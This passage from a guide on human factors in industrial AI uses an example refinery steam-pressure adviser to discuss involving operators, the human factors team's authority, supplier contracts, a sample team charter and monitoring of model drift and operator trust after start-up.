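Difficulty is a weak reason to exclude operators, because they don't need to choose the algorithm. The interviewees named more suitable work, such as labelling examples, defining test procedures and describing where the model will run. In drilling, someone has to decide which pressure readings show a "kick", an unwanted flow of fluid into the well. The risk of wrong information remains if a developer who has never seen a kick makes that decision.

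Ernstsen and colleagues discuss interactive machine learning, in which an expert without data-science training helps to teach the model. The expert lists the situations the model must handle, labels and explains patterns in the data, and checks the results. Unclear cases get an "unsure" label. The data scientist remains responsible for the algorithm. This seems a sensible division of work, but the researchers found no validated use of the approach in high-hazard industry.

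They also cite experiments in which people who had helped to build a model recognised its behaviour and trusted it more. It is unclear whether the same is true of colleagues who had no part in the work. More trust can also be a risk, because an operator who helped to train an AI adviser might check its warnings less carefully.

The most serious obstacle is limited access to operators. Subcontractors with little or no offshore experience often develop the model, and some companies use foreign labour to save money. Large companies have their own operators, while small suppliers have to compete for access to them. In Safetec's *Published in Safety Science* (2023), Jørgen Ernstsen says that subcontractors developing specialised models are often given low priority. Customers seldom required these subcontractors to involve users, and did not follow up in practice when they did. Each party may be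 acting reasonably given its own budget, but operators do not see the model until it is finished.

By the late phase, there is less for users to influence. Users at that stage mostly suggested changes to the screen. They had few words for discussing the technology and no clear picture of how the model worked, so they didn't know what else they could comment on. Meetings with users lasted from a couple of hours to a few days, and some projects held only one.

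The interviews date from 2021, when the researchers found only simple, interpretable models in operational use, and practice may have improved since. However, in 2025 Lootz and colleagues still described user representatives joining late. The difficulty also predates the use of AI, since Balfour, Skorupka and Turzynska (2012), in *Participatory design and human factors within the Norwegian oil and gas industry*, had already described the challenge of securing end-user participation offshore, even though national rules and standards called for it.

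### What overseers asked for

If users can't predict how they would work with an AI system, a team can let them try the job before asking what they need. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops that did this. The 12 participants, in groups of three, were computer science students and psychology researchers with grading experience. None of them worked in industry, and the AI system they oversaw graded student tests.

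Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Each participant then noted how they had approached the task and how it had felt, and the group sorted the notes into themes. In the second session, they sketched ideas and built a paper model of the interface they wanted.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient, and people described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One participant had a better experience by looking for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. The groups' requests concerned four things:

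- *A clear role.* Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, so as not to slip back into grading. Some added reminders to take a break or to stop.
- *Insight into the AI.* They wanted to see how certain the system was, which parts of an answer had decided the mark and where the system tended to be weak.
- *A meaningful contribution.* They wanted to start with the cases where the AI needed them most, and several groups added progress bars.
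- *Contact with others.* They wanted to discuss odd cases with colleagues, and some wanted to talk to the AI as if it were a colleague too.

An engineer might well have added an "accept" button to prove that someone had checked every answer, but the people doing the job thought it encouraged them to do the wrong work. At the refinery, an operator who has to approve every routine recommendation might similarly spend the shift repeating the adviser's work and have no attention left for unusual cases.

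But some of the participants' wishes carried risks, and some conflicted with each other. The researchers warn that a human-like AI may make people more biased or too reliant on it. One group valued the freedom to correct errors at any time but gave it up to keep the overseer's role clear. A human factors specialist can point out such risks, and users can explain what they would lose if the team removed a feature. The study involved few people and little time pressure, since a wrong mark can be corrected the next day. Its buttons and filters may not suit a control room, but the method of trying the task, reflecting alone and then designing together could work there.

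### Working practices for joint decisions

Watching real shifts helps show how the work differs from the written procedure. According to Sikkerhetsforum (2022), a Norwegian forum of employers, unions and the regulator, developers need time with end users throughout a project to understand the actual situation and run realistic tests. At the refinery, the data scientist might sit beside the console for one day shift and one night shift, counting alarms and asking the crew which earlier tools they stopped using and why. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential but were hesitant, partly because they had dealt with too many tools and outdated systems. Engineers who don't know this history could mistake reasonable doubts for resistance to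 change.

Teams can use shared scenarios to replace ambiguous words with specific events. The project leader could describe one operator alone at 3 a.m., with the phone ringing, when a fourth warning appears after three false ones. Each member then writes down what the operator will do and what happens to the compressor. Instead of asking "Is it accurate enough?", the team can ask "Does the operator check the fourth warning?" and test the answer. Waschull and Emmanouilidis (2022), in *Development and application of a human-centric co-creation design method for AI-enabled systems*, used scenarios of people and AI working together in manufacturing workshops. They report that the method encouraged participants to identify human factors issues early, which is useful but doesn't show that the finished systems were better.

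A prototype gives people something concrete to disagree about. To settle the warning threshold, the data scientist could replay one week of plant data in two versions and let operators work through both. The operators would see the difference between 50 false warnings and 10, and what it is like to miss a second event. Paper prototypes are often good enough for questions about layout or roles, but operators need to experience the warnings over time to judge the threshold.

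Written assumptions reveal what each discipline takes for granted. Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, reviewed nine articles on the petroleum sector and found that stakeholders differ over what makes a design successful. They recommend that the people concerned define success together and write a concept of operations. This document describes the problem, the goal, the users' needs and the constraints, and the team can trace every later requirement back to it. For the adviser, the assumptions might include these:

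| Assumption | Who would know if it were false |
|---|---|
| The training data contain no start-ups | Data scientist |
| The log shows when a technician was calibrating a sensor | Maintenance technician |
| An operator can check a warning in 20 seconds | Operator and human factors specialist |
| The pressure recovers 3 minutes after the valves close | Process engineer |

Someone outside the discipline should read each line of the document. The data scientist may assume that the log records calibration, while the technician knows that it often doesn't. Saghafian and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on specific design measures, so the case for such a document rests mainly on experience and common sense.

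Paid release from shifts addresses the shortage of operators' time. An operator can't label data while running a unit, and work on days off tends to attract only enthusiasts. Participants in Sikkerhetsforum's discussions wanted enough staff to free both users and workers' representatives for projects. This may cost less than managers fear. If an operator needs 10 minutes to label each of 60 past events, the job takes 10 hours, less than one 12-hour shift. Watching shifts, attending workshops and consulting colleagues will take longer. The project should pay for a replacement at the console, and its contracts should promise subcontractors a set number of hours with operators.

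Recording dissent protects lower-ranking members and helps the team remember what was disputed. Members can write down their views before the discussion, as the workshop participants did, so that the most senior person doesn't determine the answer. If disagreement remains, the record should contain the objection, the reason and the evidence that would settle it. The safety engineer might write: "Two missed events in ten are too many if operators stop watching the pressure themselves. Test this in the simulator." None of the studies described here tested such a record, and its value depends on managers not using it against the people who objected.

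Finally, a named person has to make the decision. Otherwise, a disagreement usually continues until the team runs out of time and keeps the version already in the software. Naming someone doesn't help unless that person has the formal authority to delay the project. At the refinery, this could be the operations manager, who has to deal with both false warnings and compressor trips. The manager might keep the original threshold for now, ask the data scientist to add boiler switching to the model, and have crews try both versions in the simulator. The decision should come with a written answer to the safety engineer and a review date.

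### When participation is token

A company can follow most of these practices and still ignore what people tell it. Some evidence supports the criticism that participation is often token. In 2022 Sikkerhetsforum's working group held 16 discussions with 31 people, including users, managers, union representatives and researchers. It concluded that cooperation between employers and workers was weaker in digital projects than elsewhere in the Norwegian petroleum industry. Projects often involved workers only at implementation, after the solution was fixed. Union representatives with special knowledge of privacy and monitoring said they were called in too late to have any real influence. Others had a formal role but nobody listened to them, perhaps because they lacked information or were too unsure of the subject to speak up.

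In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) surveyed manufacturing research on systems that monitor workers' fatigue or adjust their tasks. They found that workers almost never take part in the adaptive processes that affect their own tasks and workload, even though the field describes itself as human-centric. The survey covers published research, so it may miss what companies do privately.

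Other evidence counts against the charge. Most of Ernstsen and colleagues' interviewees said that suppliers kept improving their products after installation in response to users. Some people who spoke to Sikkerhetsforum had been involved from the start and reported better solutions, faster projects and fewer serious conflicts. Crews who had helped to choose the apps and layout for their handheld tablets were positive about them, while crews with little involvement reported more problems. The less involved crews had also received too little training and support, so involvement may not explain the whole difference.

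It is fairer to say that participation is often real but narrow. Operators influence the screen, and much less often the model, the data or the decision to use AI at all. Consultation means that the team asks for people's views. Influence requires more:

- The decision is still open, and there is money and time to change it.
- The participants have the information and training to judge the proposal.
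- They can raise subjects that the project leader left off the agenda, such as staffing.
- Someone has to answer each objection with a reason.

A simple way to check whether operators influenced the design is to trace a few of their objections from the meeting to the finished system. If every accepted suggestion concerns colours and layout, the operators probably had little say in anything else. A rejected suggestion doesn't prove that participation was token, because operators can be wrong and the team may have had a good reason. Operators can also have influence without a veto. The company remains responsible for the plant's safety, and giving each group a veto could leave a dangerous old system in place.

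Some Norwegian projects also confused user involvement with worker participation through elected representatives. According to participants in Sikkerhetsforum's discussions, these projects tended to forget the representatives. Tendering and contracts could also keep a supplier's own employees from taking part. The working group recommended treating digital projects as organisational change, so that the usual rules for involving workers apply from the start. In *New technology must take people into account* (2022), the regulator, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, also called for "genuine worker participation" at an early stage.

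Unions elsewhere want a continuing role. TUC's *Worker-centred technology* (2026), written for the Welsh branch of Britain's trade union federation, reports on a workshop with more than 20 union representatives and officers. They wanted technology that workers can trust, that preserves skills and that remains under human oversight. They also wanted strong "co-governance", in which workers share in governing the technology. The report proposes pilot projects in Wales, so there are no results yet.

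Guides for companies put more emphasis on method. SEISMEC (2025), a European project with 16 pilot companies, recommends designing with workers, giving continuous feedback and feeding workers' input into the company's processes. Some Norwegian sites already did something similar for their tablets. An onshore group handled the crews' suggestions, reported regularly on the status of those suggestions and held online meetings for all the offshore shifts. *What if operators are not skilled?* (2025) offers a scale from −1 to 5 for grading a manufacturer's readiness for participation. Such a scale is more useful if workers help choose the score, since managers may consider a meeting an open discussion when operators consider it a presentation.

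SEISMEC also plans to survey workers directly. Its *Before introducing AI at work, find out what workers really think* (2026) describes a survey that workers help to write. They answer it before or at the start of a new technology's introduction, and again towards the end of the project. It covers trust, fairness, job quality and participation, alongside interviews and observation. There are no results yet. The answers could show whether workers feel that the company listened to them, but finding out whether it changed a decision because of what they said would require comparing the survey with the record of objections and replies.

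## Where should the team sit, and what authority does it need?

Recording objections only helps if somebody has the power to act on them. Suppose that a week before the refinery's adviser is due to start up, two of the six crews in the simulator trial cut steam to the wrong equipment after a misleading warning. The human factors specialist wants a new display and a second trial. The project leader has a deadline, controls the budget and writes the specialist's annual appraisal. Whether the refinery fixes the display depends on who can postpone start-up, who would pay for the second trial and whom the specialist can turn to if the project leader refuses.

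### The nuclear regulator's model

The most fully specified model of a team's authority comes from the NRC, in the same document that lists the members' areas of expertise. By "team" the NRC means whichever unit or units are responsible for human factors, so a company doesn't need a department of that name. The team should:

- write the human factors plans and procedures
- oversee and review all human factors work in design, development and testing, and propose solutions to problems
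- verify that others carry out its recommendations
- make sure that the work follows the plans
- schedule the work and its milestones.

Teams can easily neglect to check what happens to their recommendations. A specialist may recommend a separate sensor for an alarm, see the recommendation recorded in the minutes and never learn that someone later removed the sensor to save money.

An applicant for a nuclear licence has to show where the team sits in the engineering organisation, whom it reports to and how it communicates with other units. If several units share the work, one of them must be responsible for the whole plan. Without a lead unit at the refinery, data science, control engineering and operations could each assume that another was checking how the adviser behaves when a sensor fails. The applicant also describes how responsibility will pass between units as the project moves from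 design to start-up.

The team's most important power is to hold back a product until someone has dealt with a deficiency. For example, it should be able to stop further work on a display, or stop its delivery, installation or use. For an AI system, this power should also cover each version of the model, because a new version can change what operators are told without changing the display.

The NRC wants the overall project schedule to include human factors milestones, such as the date when a simulator will be ready. If the supplier has to finish the adviser's screens in March and the simulator isn't available until June, anyone reading the schedule can see that the trial will come too late to influence the screens. The applicant should also list its assumptions, including any staffing plan that managers fixed before the human factors work began. A decision to cut the night crew from two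 operators to one would then be listed as an assumption given to the team, so nobody could later present it as the team's finding.

The NRC expects a system for tracking unresolved problems, which can be one the plant already has. The applicant decides in advance which issues to track, and who logs them, follows them up, resolves them and accepts the outcome. An issue stays open until its possible effect on people's performance is acceptably small. The team has to justify any decision to do nothing. The record of a solution should also make sense to an outsider. If the complaint was that another window hides the adviser's warning, "Display changed" would be a poor record, because a reader couldn't tell whether operators can now see the warning.

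Finally, every subcontract that contributes to the human factors work should contain human factors requirements. The applicant periodically checks that subcontractors meet them, and its plan states when and how.

### What a factory or refinery could adopt

These criteria are for reviewing nuclear applicants, so a refinery is free to choose among them. The NRC adjusts them too. *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), by NRC staff, explains that the criteria were meant for large conventional reactors and that using them unchanged for other designs could lead to reviews out of proportion to the risk. Reviewers can instead concentrate on the parts of a design that matter most to safety and could make it hard for people to do what safety requires.

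A refinery has little use for the formal plans and summary reports that applicants submit to the NRC, but it can name a lead unit, list its assumptions, add human factors milestones to the schedule and track issues in its existing system, all at little cost. Using the power to hold back a product costs more because it can delay the project. Without that power the team can only advise, so it is the one most worth having for a system that affects safety.

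A nuclear applicant that ignores its human factors team may have trouble getting a licence, which gives managers a reason to listen. The refinery can't copy that regulator. Where no regulator reviews the design before start-up, the team has only the power that executives give it, and they may be tempted to withdraw that power as a deadline approaches. The refinery should therefore put the team's powers in writing and have someone senior to the project leader guarantee them.

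### Four ways to organise the specialists

A company can keep its human factors specialists in a central department, place them in project teams, hire consultants, or train engineers from other disciplines as "champions". The table compares typical versions of each arrangement. Its entries, including those on cost, are judgements, and a particular company may do better or worse.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access to decisions | Cost | Typical failure |
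|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central department | High, if its head reports outside the projects | Good at formal reviews, weaker in daily design work | Permanent salaries, shared by all projects | Comments arrive after engineers have settled the design |
| Specialists in projects | Low, if the project leader controls their work and pay | Very good | At least part of a salary for each project | A lone specialist gives way to the majority |
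| Outside consultants | Fairly high, though they may want to be hired again | Depends on when the client calls them | High per day, low for occasional work | They review a design that is too late to change |
| Trained champions | Low, because they judge their own team's work | Good for small, everyday decisions | A course and a few hours a week | They take on problems that need a specialist |

A strong central group can lose its influence, as happened at Boeing. An expert panel that reviewed the company for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported in 2024 that Boeing's human factors specialists had once worked closely together in the Seattle area. They were integral to designing the flight decks of the 757 and 767, and the panel called Boeing's human factors work in that period "the gold standard". Their influence then eroded as Boeing reorganised, decentralised, cut staff and moved its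 headquarters. Because Boeing made several changes, the case doesn't show that decentralisation alone caused the decline. Boeing told the panel that it was rebuilding this expertise.

Decentralisation seems to have helped at Nortel Networks, a telecommunications company. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference work for usability specialists, quotes a 2002 account that human factors work there became more influential after the company broke up its separate human factors group. It also warns that specialists spread across projects can feel isolated and outnumbered, and may miss lessons from other projects. It advises that a strong central group can be better for an organisation new to user-centred design, and that the best structure may change as the organisation gains experience. A plant buying its first AI system is probably new to user-centred design.

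Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, made ergonomics a core engineering discipline. Carey (2007), in *Integrating ergonomics into engineering and engineering into ergonomics*, saw potential benefits well beyond screen design, in system design, standards, commercial arrangements and staff competence. These benefits had not been measured.

Many companies have had nobody to place in either structure. Johnsen, in *Is human factors missing in the blunt end*, reviewed four oil and gas control centres and found that the organisations usually had no human factors experts during design. (The "blunt end" is where managers and designers make decisions, away from the operation itself.) One project had 170 surveillance cameras and no human factors guidelines for them. Johnsen cites Airbus as a company that gave the discipline a stronger position, going from 1 expert to 20,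 but doesn't report what changed as a result.

Consultants depend heavily on their client. In the lower-scoring of Edmonds' two emergency-service control rooms, the project team allowed only a review after construction had begun. The room had problems with noise, lighting and layout, and the operators' difficulties led to several more reviews once it was in use. The other room's team welcomed specialists because it had learned from reviews of its previous upgrade.

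For a single project, consultants are often the cheapest choice. Suppose a consultant's day costs three times as much as an employee's, and an employee works 220 days a year. Hiring a specialist then becomes cheaper once the company needs more than about 73 days of work a year.

The nearest example of champions is also at Boeing, where they teach colleagues about safety management, not human factors. The FAA's panel approved of this and recommended expanding it, but found that many employees did not show knowledge of the company's safety management efforts. Champions may therefore need a lot of time and support before they make a difference. *Repositioning human factors*, produced for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explored how to make human factors more central to decision makers in oil and gas, chemicals and nuclear power, and suggested training as the main way to improve their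 knowledge. A trained engineer at the refinery could notice that a warning gives no reason and call a specialist, but shouldn't assess the console operator's workload alone.

People's attitudes towards human factors can weaken any of these arrangements. Waterson and Lemalu-Kolose (2010), in *Exploring the social and organisational aspects of human factors integration*, studied a human factors team working with the British defence industry and found that such attitudes were one of the barriers. A company with several plants could reasonably combine the arrangements. One or two specialists would work inside projects but report to a technical or safety director, consultants would run the independent trials, and champions would spot problems early.

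### Independence and integration

A specialist who works with the engineers every day hears about decisions while they are still open, but also comes to share the engineers' deadline and may not want to disappoint them. An outsider can object more freely, though often only after the design has become expensive to change.

NASA tries to get both advantages through what it calls technical authority. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, an older guide to the engineering version, the specialist's funding comes from outside the project and engineering managers sign the specialist's appraisal. But the specialist sits on the project's change and review boards, and so takes part in its decisions.

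A similar authority covers health, medicine and human performance. In a directive for the year to August 2026, NASA (2025) let its representatives in spaceflight programmes decide some matters alone, provided that the decision did not increase risk and they informed their superiors. Anything that increased risk went to the chief health and medical officer. The same division suits a refinery, where the specialist could approve a clearer label alone but would refer a proposal to remove an alarm to someone more senior.

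The refinery can protect the specialist's independence with a separate budget line controlled by the operations director. It would pay for the specialist's time, the operators' release from shifts and the simulator trials. If this money were part of the general project budget, it would be tempting to cut the trials as soon as the software went over budget.

Hold points, which are stages that work may not pass until a named person or group agrees, give the team a say at the moments that matter. The refinery might choose four:

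1. Before signing a contract, the team confirms that operators would have time to use the warnings and that the supplier will allow proper tests.
2. Before the supplier builds the final screens, operators have tried a prototype and the safety engineer has finished the hazard analysis.
3. Before warnings appear in the control room, crews have passed the simulator trial and completed their training.
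4. Before the adviser gets a new model or wider powers, the team decides which tests to repeat.

Adding many more sign-offs could backfire, since people who have to give one every week may start approving things out of habit. Each hold also needs a written reason and a condition for lifting it, so that nobody can use it to bargain over something else.

An executive can override a hold, and may sometimes have good reason to proceed with a problem unsolved. As in NASA's directive, the people assessing such an exception should document the reason for it, its effect on risk, the concerns colleagues raised, the planned remedies with dates, and the name and role of the manager accepting the risk. NASA's exceptions to flight readiness normally cover only one mission. At the refinery, an exception could cover one unit for 30 days, after which staff would switch off the adviser unless the executive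 signed again.

The specialist also needs a way to appeal the project leader's decisions. At NASA, people assessing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or raise a formal dissent. Whoever disagrees decides whether the matter is serious enough for a formal dissent, which can then go up level by level, to the head of the agency if necessary. A refinery needs only two levels, perhaps the operations director and then the site director, each with two working days to answer.

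Boeing's pilots lacked a dependable route of this kind. The FAA's panel found that their views did not consistently reach the highest-level decision meetings, and some interviewees thought that whether pilots were heard depended on who held the executive posts. The panel recommended giving the top pilot more authority and creating a documented process for answering flight crews' safety concerns. It also learned that managers could end up investigating reports from their own part of the organisation, which made some employees hesitant to report. An operator who criticises the refinery's adviser should therefore get an answer from someone other than the project leader.

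NASA's documents describe rules but don't report results, so they don't show that separate funding or formal dissent leads to better designs. The argument for both is that they remove conflicts of interest. Both work best as a last resort. NASA wants its specialists to find solutions and acceptable compromises with the project, not just monitor compliance.

### Contracts for bought-in AI

When a plant buys its AI, the supplier does much of the design, and the team has only the authority over the supplier that the contract gives it. According to Havtil, Norwegian petroleum companies want to use ready-made components and products to cut costs and simplify integration, even though these were often made for other industries or purposes. Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, who leads Havtil's work on AI, stresses that the companies must own and control the risk of new technology, including technology they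 buy.

This is reasonable because the operating company decides where to use the model, how many operators watch it and what protects the plant if it fails. A contract can make the supplier pay for damage from a bad update, but the payment doesn't prevent a fire. The supplier is also too far away to take over the console if something goes wrong at night.

The human factors specialist should help to write the contract. NASA involves its health and human performance representatives from the first request for information to the evaluation of bids, and they have to agree to the requirements placed on contractors. For the refinery's adviser, the contract might secure the following:

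| Subject | Possible terms | What they allow the team to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of any new model, training data or warning threshold; no automatic installation; a way back to the previous version | Repeat the relevant tests before operators see the change |
| Data documentation | The types of plant, periods and operating conditions in the training data; who labelled the events; known weaknesses | Decide when the adviser should be off |
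| Access for testing | A copy for the simulator, with permission to feed it false readings and record its output | Test failures as well as the supplier's demonstrations |
| Maintenance | Who checks accuracy, who retrains the model, how quickly the supplier responds and when support ends | Get faults repaired and plan for a replacement |
| Human factors | Evidence of tests with users; agreed hours with the refinery's operators; regular compliance checks | Find problems before the supplier finishes the product |

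These terms are suggestions based on the NRC's and NASA's practice and on CISA's advice about contracts. They need some flexibility. For instance, thirty days is too long to wait for an urgent security fix. The supplier could install such a fix immediately, as long as the refinery is allowed to keep the adviser switched off until it has checked the result.

Suppliers may object that their training data are confidential, and a small customer has little bargaining power. A summary will often be enough, since the team needs to know whether the data include plant start-ups but doesn't need another refinery's records. If a supplier won't permit independent tests, the refinery can limit the product to uses where a wrong answer does little harm, or buy a different one. The duty to give notice of changes should also extend to the supplier's own suppliers. Otherwise, a firm that builds its adviser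 on another company's language model may learn of a change only after the refinery's operators have noticed it.

### A sample charter

A charter puts the team's powers in writing before the first dispute. This one is for the refinery's adviser, and another company would change the roles, periods and hold points to suit its own risks.

*Charter of the steam-pressure adviser team*

1. *Purpose.* The team designs the adviser so that operators can tell when it is wrong and have time to act.
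2. *Scope.* Its work covers the model, displays, alarms, procedures, training and console staffing, from the first proposal until the refinery retires the adviser.
3. *Leadership.* Operations is the lead unit. The operations manager answers for the human factors plan and makes design decisions after hearing the team.
4. *Members.* The core members are the project leader, an operator, a process engineer, the human factors specialist and a data scientist. The safety delegate receives all plans and may attend any meeting.
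5. *Independence.* The human factors specialist works in the project but reports to the head of safety, who also writes the specialist's appraisal.
6. *Budget.* The operations director controls a separate budget for specialist work, operators' release from shifts and trials. The project leader may not use it for anything else.
7. *Hold points.* Work stops before contract signature, final screen design, start-up and any change to the model or its powers. It continues when the human factors specialist, the safety engineer and the operator agree in writing. Anyone who refuses states the reason and what would resolve it.
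8. *Exceptions.* Only the site director may override a hold. The director records the reason, the risk, all objections and the planned remedy. An exception lasts no more than 30 days.
9. *Disagreement.* Any member may take an objection to the operations director and then to the site director. Each replies in writing within two working days. Managers may not penalise anyone for objecting.
10. *Issues.* The team logs every human factors problem in the refinery's existing tracking system, with an owner and a date. An operator confirms the solution before the team closes the issue.
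11. *Suppliers.* No contract goes for signature until the team has checked its terms on model changes, data, testing, maintenance and human factors.
12. *Review.* The site director and the safety delegate review this charter every year and after any serious failure of the adviser.

Signatures: site director, operations director, head of safety, project leader, safety delegate

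## How does oversight keep working after start-up?

The charter applies until the refinery retires the adviser, but most of the adviser's designers will have moved to other projects within a year. A simulator trial shows that certain crews could work with one version of the model on the plant as it was then. The plant, the model and the crews will all change, sometimes without anyone deciding that they should.

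At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University called AI maintenance a major risk that people often overlook. New data keep arriving, and someone has to clean them, organise them and update the model. She linked this risk to using a system in a new place. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded to San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses, and one of its cars crashed into such a bus. A refinery takes a similar risk when it copies the adviser to a second unit. In *Deploying AI*, Cummings lists lessons from self-driving cars, including that maintaining AI is as important as creating it.

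Norwegian inspectors have seen the same neglect offshore. Lootz and colleagues found little attention to the maintenance that prevents model drift, and it was sometimes unclear whether the supplier or the operating company would maintain a system. In *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, dated February, Lootz (2026) still described companies' maintenance plans as somewhat unclear. Neither source gives numbers, but both support Cummings's argument with evidence from a different industry.

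### What to monitor

The NRC already has a model for overseeing people's performance, which it calls human performance monitoring. It expects a nuclear plant to check throughout its life that the conclusions of its simulator trials still hold, but not to repeat the full trial. Monitoring begins when the plant first loads fuel and focuses on the actions that matter most for safety. It should reveal a decline early enough for the plant to correct it, for example during regular simulator training. Some emergencies are impossible to measure or simulate, so the plant uses the closest information it has. When performance falls, the plant has to find the cause and check whether it could affect other crews or equipment.

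These criteria date from 2012 and concern people, so an AI-enabled plant has to monitor the model as well. The table shows a possible programme for the refinery's adviser. The limits are examples, and each plant should set its own using its trial results.

| What can change | What to measure | Who looks, and how often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | True, false and missed warnings | Data scientist and process engineer, weekly | False warnings double, or the model misses 8 of 40 events: find the cause, then retrain or restrict use |
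| Supplier updates | The installed version, and its output on a fixed set of recorded data | Control engineer, weekly and at each update | An unannounced difference: return to the previous version |
| New staff | Whether they spot wrong warnings in the simulator | Trainer, before the first shift alone and three months later | One person fails: more training. Several fail: redesign the display or the training |
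| Workarounds | Muted sounds, altered thresholds, notes on the console | Human factors specialist, on one day shift and one night shift each quarter | Two crews use the same workaround: redesign |
| Manual skill | Time and errors in drills with the adviser off | Trainer, every six months | A crew does worse than before start-up: more practice without the adviser |
| Too much trust | Response to wrong warnings in the simulator | Human factors specialist, every six months | A crew follows a wrong warning: retrain the crew and review the display |
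| Too little trust | True warnings that operators reject, ignore or answer late | Operator and human factors specialist, weekly | Two in a week: check the model first, then the display |

The operations manager should withdraw the adviser if crews do no better with it than without it, or if nobody can explain a serious decline.

Missed events should be counted over more than a week. In tests the adviser missed 1 real event in 10, and the unit has about ten a week, so chance will produce two or more misses in about one week out of four even if the model hasn't changed. Over 40 events, or about four weeks, chance will produce eight or more misses only about 4% of the time, so eight is a more useful limit. A limit of two misses a month would suit only a unit with far fewer events. If a unit has just two or three events a year, the group should investigate every miss.

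The share of warnings that operators accept means little until someone compares it with what happened next.

| | Operators act on the warning | Operators reject or ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was true | Oversight is working | They trust the adviser too little, or had no time |
| The warning was false | They trust it too much, or couldn't tell | Oversight is working |

DNV's *Optimizing Human-AI Collaboration for Trustworthy and Responsible Industrial AI* describes how trust can grow with repeated use, as operators get used to a system and refine their expectations. This growth is welcome only while the system deserves the trust. A year of good model performance is a reason to keep testing the crews with wrong warnings in the simulator, because people may watch less closely when accuracy improves, as David Bates of Harvard University warned at the National Academies workshop.

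The comparison can also mislead when an operator acts on a warning. If the operator cuts steam and the pressure holds, either the cut prevented a dip or no dip was coming. The process engineer has to judge which from the readings taken before the operator acted, and should label some cases "unknown". If the data scientist counts every such case as a false warning, retraining could teach the model to stop giving warnings that prevented dips.

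The trainer should compare the results of manual drills with the crew's performance before start-up. Suppose a crew took 5 minutes to stabilise the unit before start-up, 6 minutes six months later and 7 minutes after a year. Each result is only a minute worse than the last, but the crew now takes 40% longer than it did before start-up. The trainer should also look at new operators separately, because a crew's average can hide that one member has never handled a dip without the adviser.

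### Handing over to an operating group

The design team can hand over to a smaller operating group if that group still has people who understand the model, the plant and the operators. At the refinery, a process engineer might lead the group, which would also include operators from two crews, a data scientist and a human factors specialist who comes for a day or two each month. The data scientist could work for the supplier if someone at the refinery can check the results.

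Before handover, the team checks that the installed adviser, procedures and training match those in the simulator trial. It then gives the group the expected rates of true, false and missed warnings, the list of assumptions, the unsolved problems and the instructions for returning to an earlier version. Documents won't convey everything, so the team and the group should overlap for perhaps three months.

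The NRC lists problems to look for soon after a modification. Staff may not know the new equipment well enough, may keep habits from the old screen that are wrong on the new one, or may struggle to combine old and new displays in one task. Teamwork can suffer too. Tara Behrend told the National Academies workshop about a study in which colleagues collaborated less well after adopting the voice assistant Alexa. In a control room, operators might stop telling each other about falling pressure because they assume everyone has seen the warning.

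Operators need a quick way to report what they observe to the people who can change the model. When rejecting a warning, an operator could touch one of four reasons on the screen: false, too late, wrong cause or already dealt with. Giving a reason should be optional, so that it doesn't become another task during an upset. The process engineer reads the reasons each morning and can ask the operations manager to switch the adviser off. The whole group meets weekly, decides whether the problem lies in the data, the display or the procedure, and posts an answer in the control room. If operators get no answers, they will probably stop giving reasons, and the group could mistake their silence for satisfaction.

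Some problems will never appear in this record, so someone also has to visit the control room. They might find a handwritten note saying "ignore it when pump B is running", which would show the data scientist where to look for a weakness in the model.

### When crews start ignoring a warning

Suppose the refinery starts to process a heavier crude oil. The unit's demand for steam now swings more widely, and the model treats many of these harmless swings as the start of a dip. The weekly record looks like this:

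| | Before the change | First week after | Fourth week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| False warnings | 25 | 72 | 72 |
| Real events without a warning | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| True warnings that crews acted on | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the crews' response to warnings gets worse, although the model does not. By the fourth week, they are ignoring half of the true warnings. Only one warning in ten is true, so they have good reason to doubt any particular one.

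A supervisor who saw only the last row might remind crews to check every warning. At 20 seconds each, 80 checks would take less than half an hour a week, but the reminder wouldn't make the warnings more accurate. A data scientist who saw only the first three rows might retrain the model without knowing that the crude had changed or that crews had stopped responding.

In the weekly meeting, an operator mentions that false warnings began after a switch to another storage tank. The process engineer knows that this tank holds the heavier crude. The operations manager switches the adviser off whenever the unit runs on that crude and tells all the crews to rely on the existing alarms. If the adviser stayed on, managers could count on a warning that operators no longer use.

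The model keeps running with its display hidden. After the plant has run on the heavier crude for four weeks, the data scientist has about 40 real events to work with. The retrained model has to pass tests on both crudes, since a model that improves on one may get worse on the other. Crews then try it in the simulator. Crew members who learned to ignore the adviser may keep ignoring it after the repair, so the human factors specialist watches their responses for several weeks once it is back in use.

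If the model still performs badly, the refinery can restrict it to the lighter crude or withdraw it. If the warnings are good but operators still respond late, the display or the procedure needs redesign. The refinery should also have acted sooner. Its buyers knew about the new crude before it arrived, and next time they should tell the operating group.

### Which changes reopen the design

Industrial plants use a procedure called management of change to review modifications before making them. For AI, the procedure has to cover changes that don't alter the software, such as a new type of crude oil. The amount of retesting can depend on whether the change affects what operators see, what they have to do or how long they have to do it.

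| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A security fix that leaves the output the same | A comparison on recorded data |
| A retrained model or a new threshold | Tests on all normal operating conditions, hidden running and the time budget; a simulator trial if warnings come later or are false more often than in the last trial |
| A new raw material or major equipment | A check of the model on the first live data, before crews rely on it |
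| A new screen, sound or wording | Training and a simulator trial of the affected tasks |
| Another unit, fewer staff or power to act automatically | Task analysis, hazard analysis and a full simulator trial |

If a new version runs beside the old one, its display should stay hidden or be clearly marked as inactive. The NRC warns that staff may otherwise use it by mistake.

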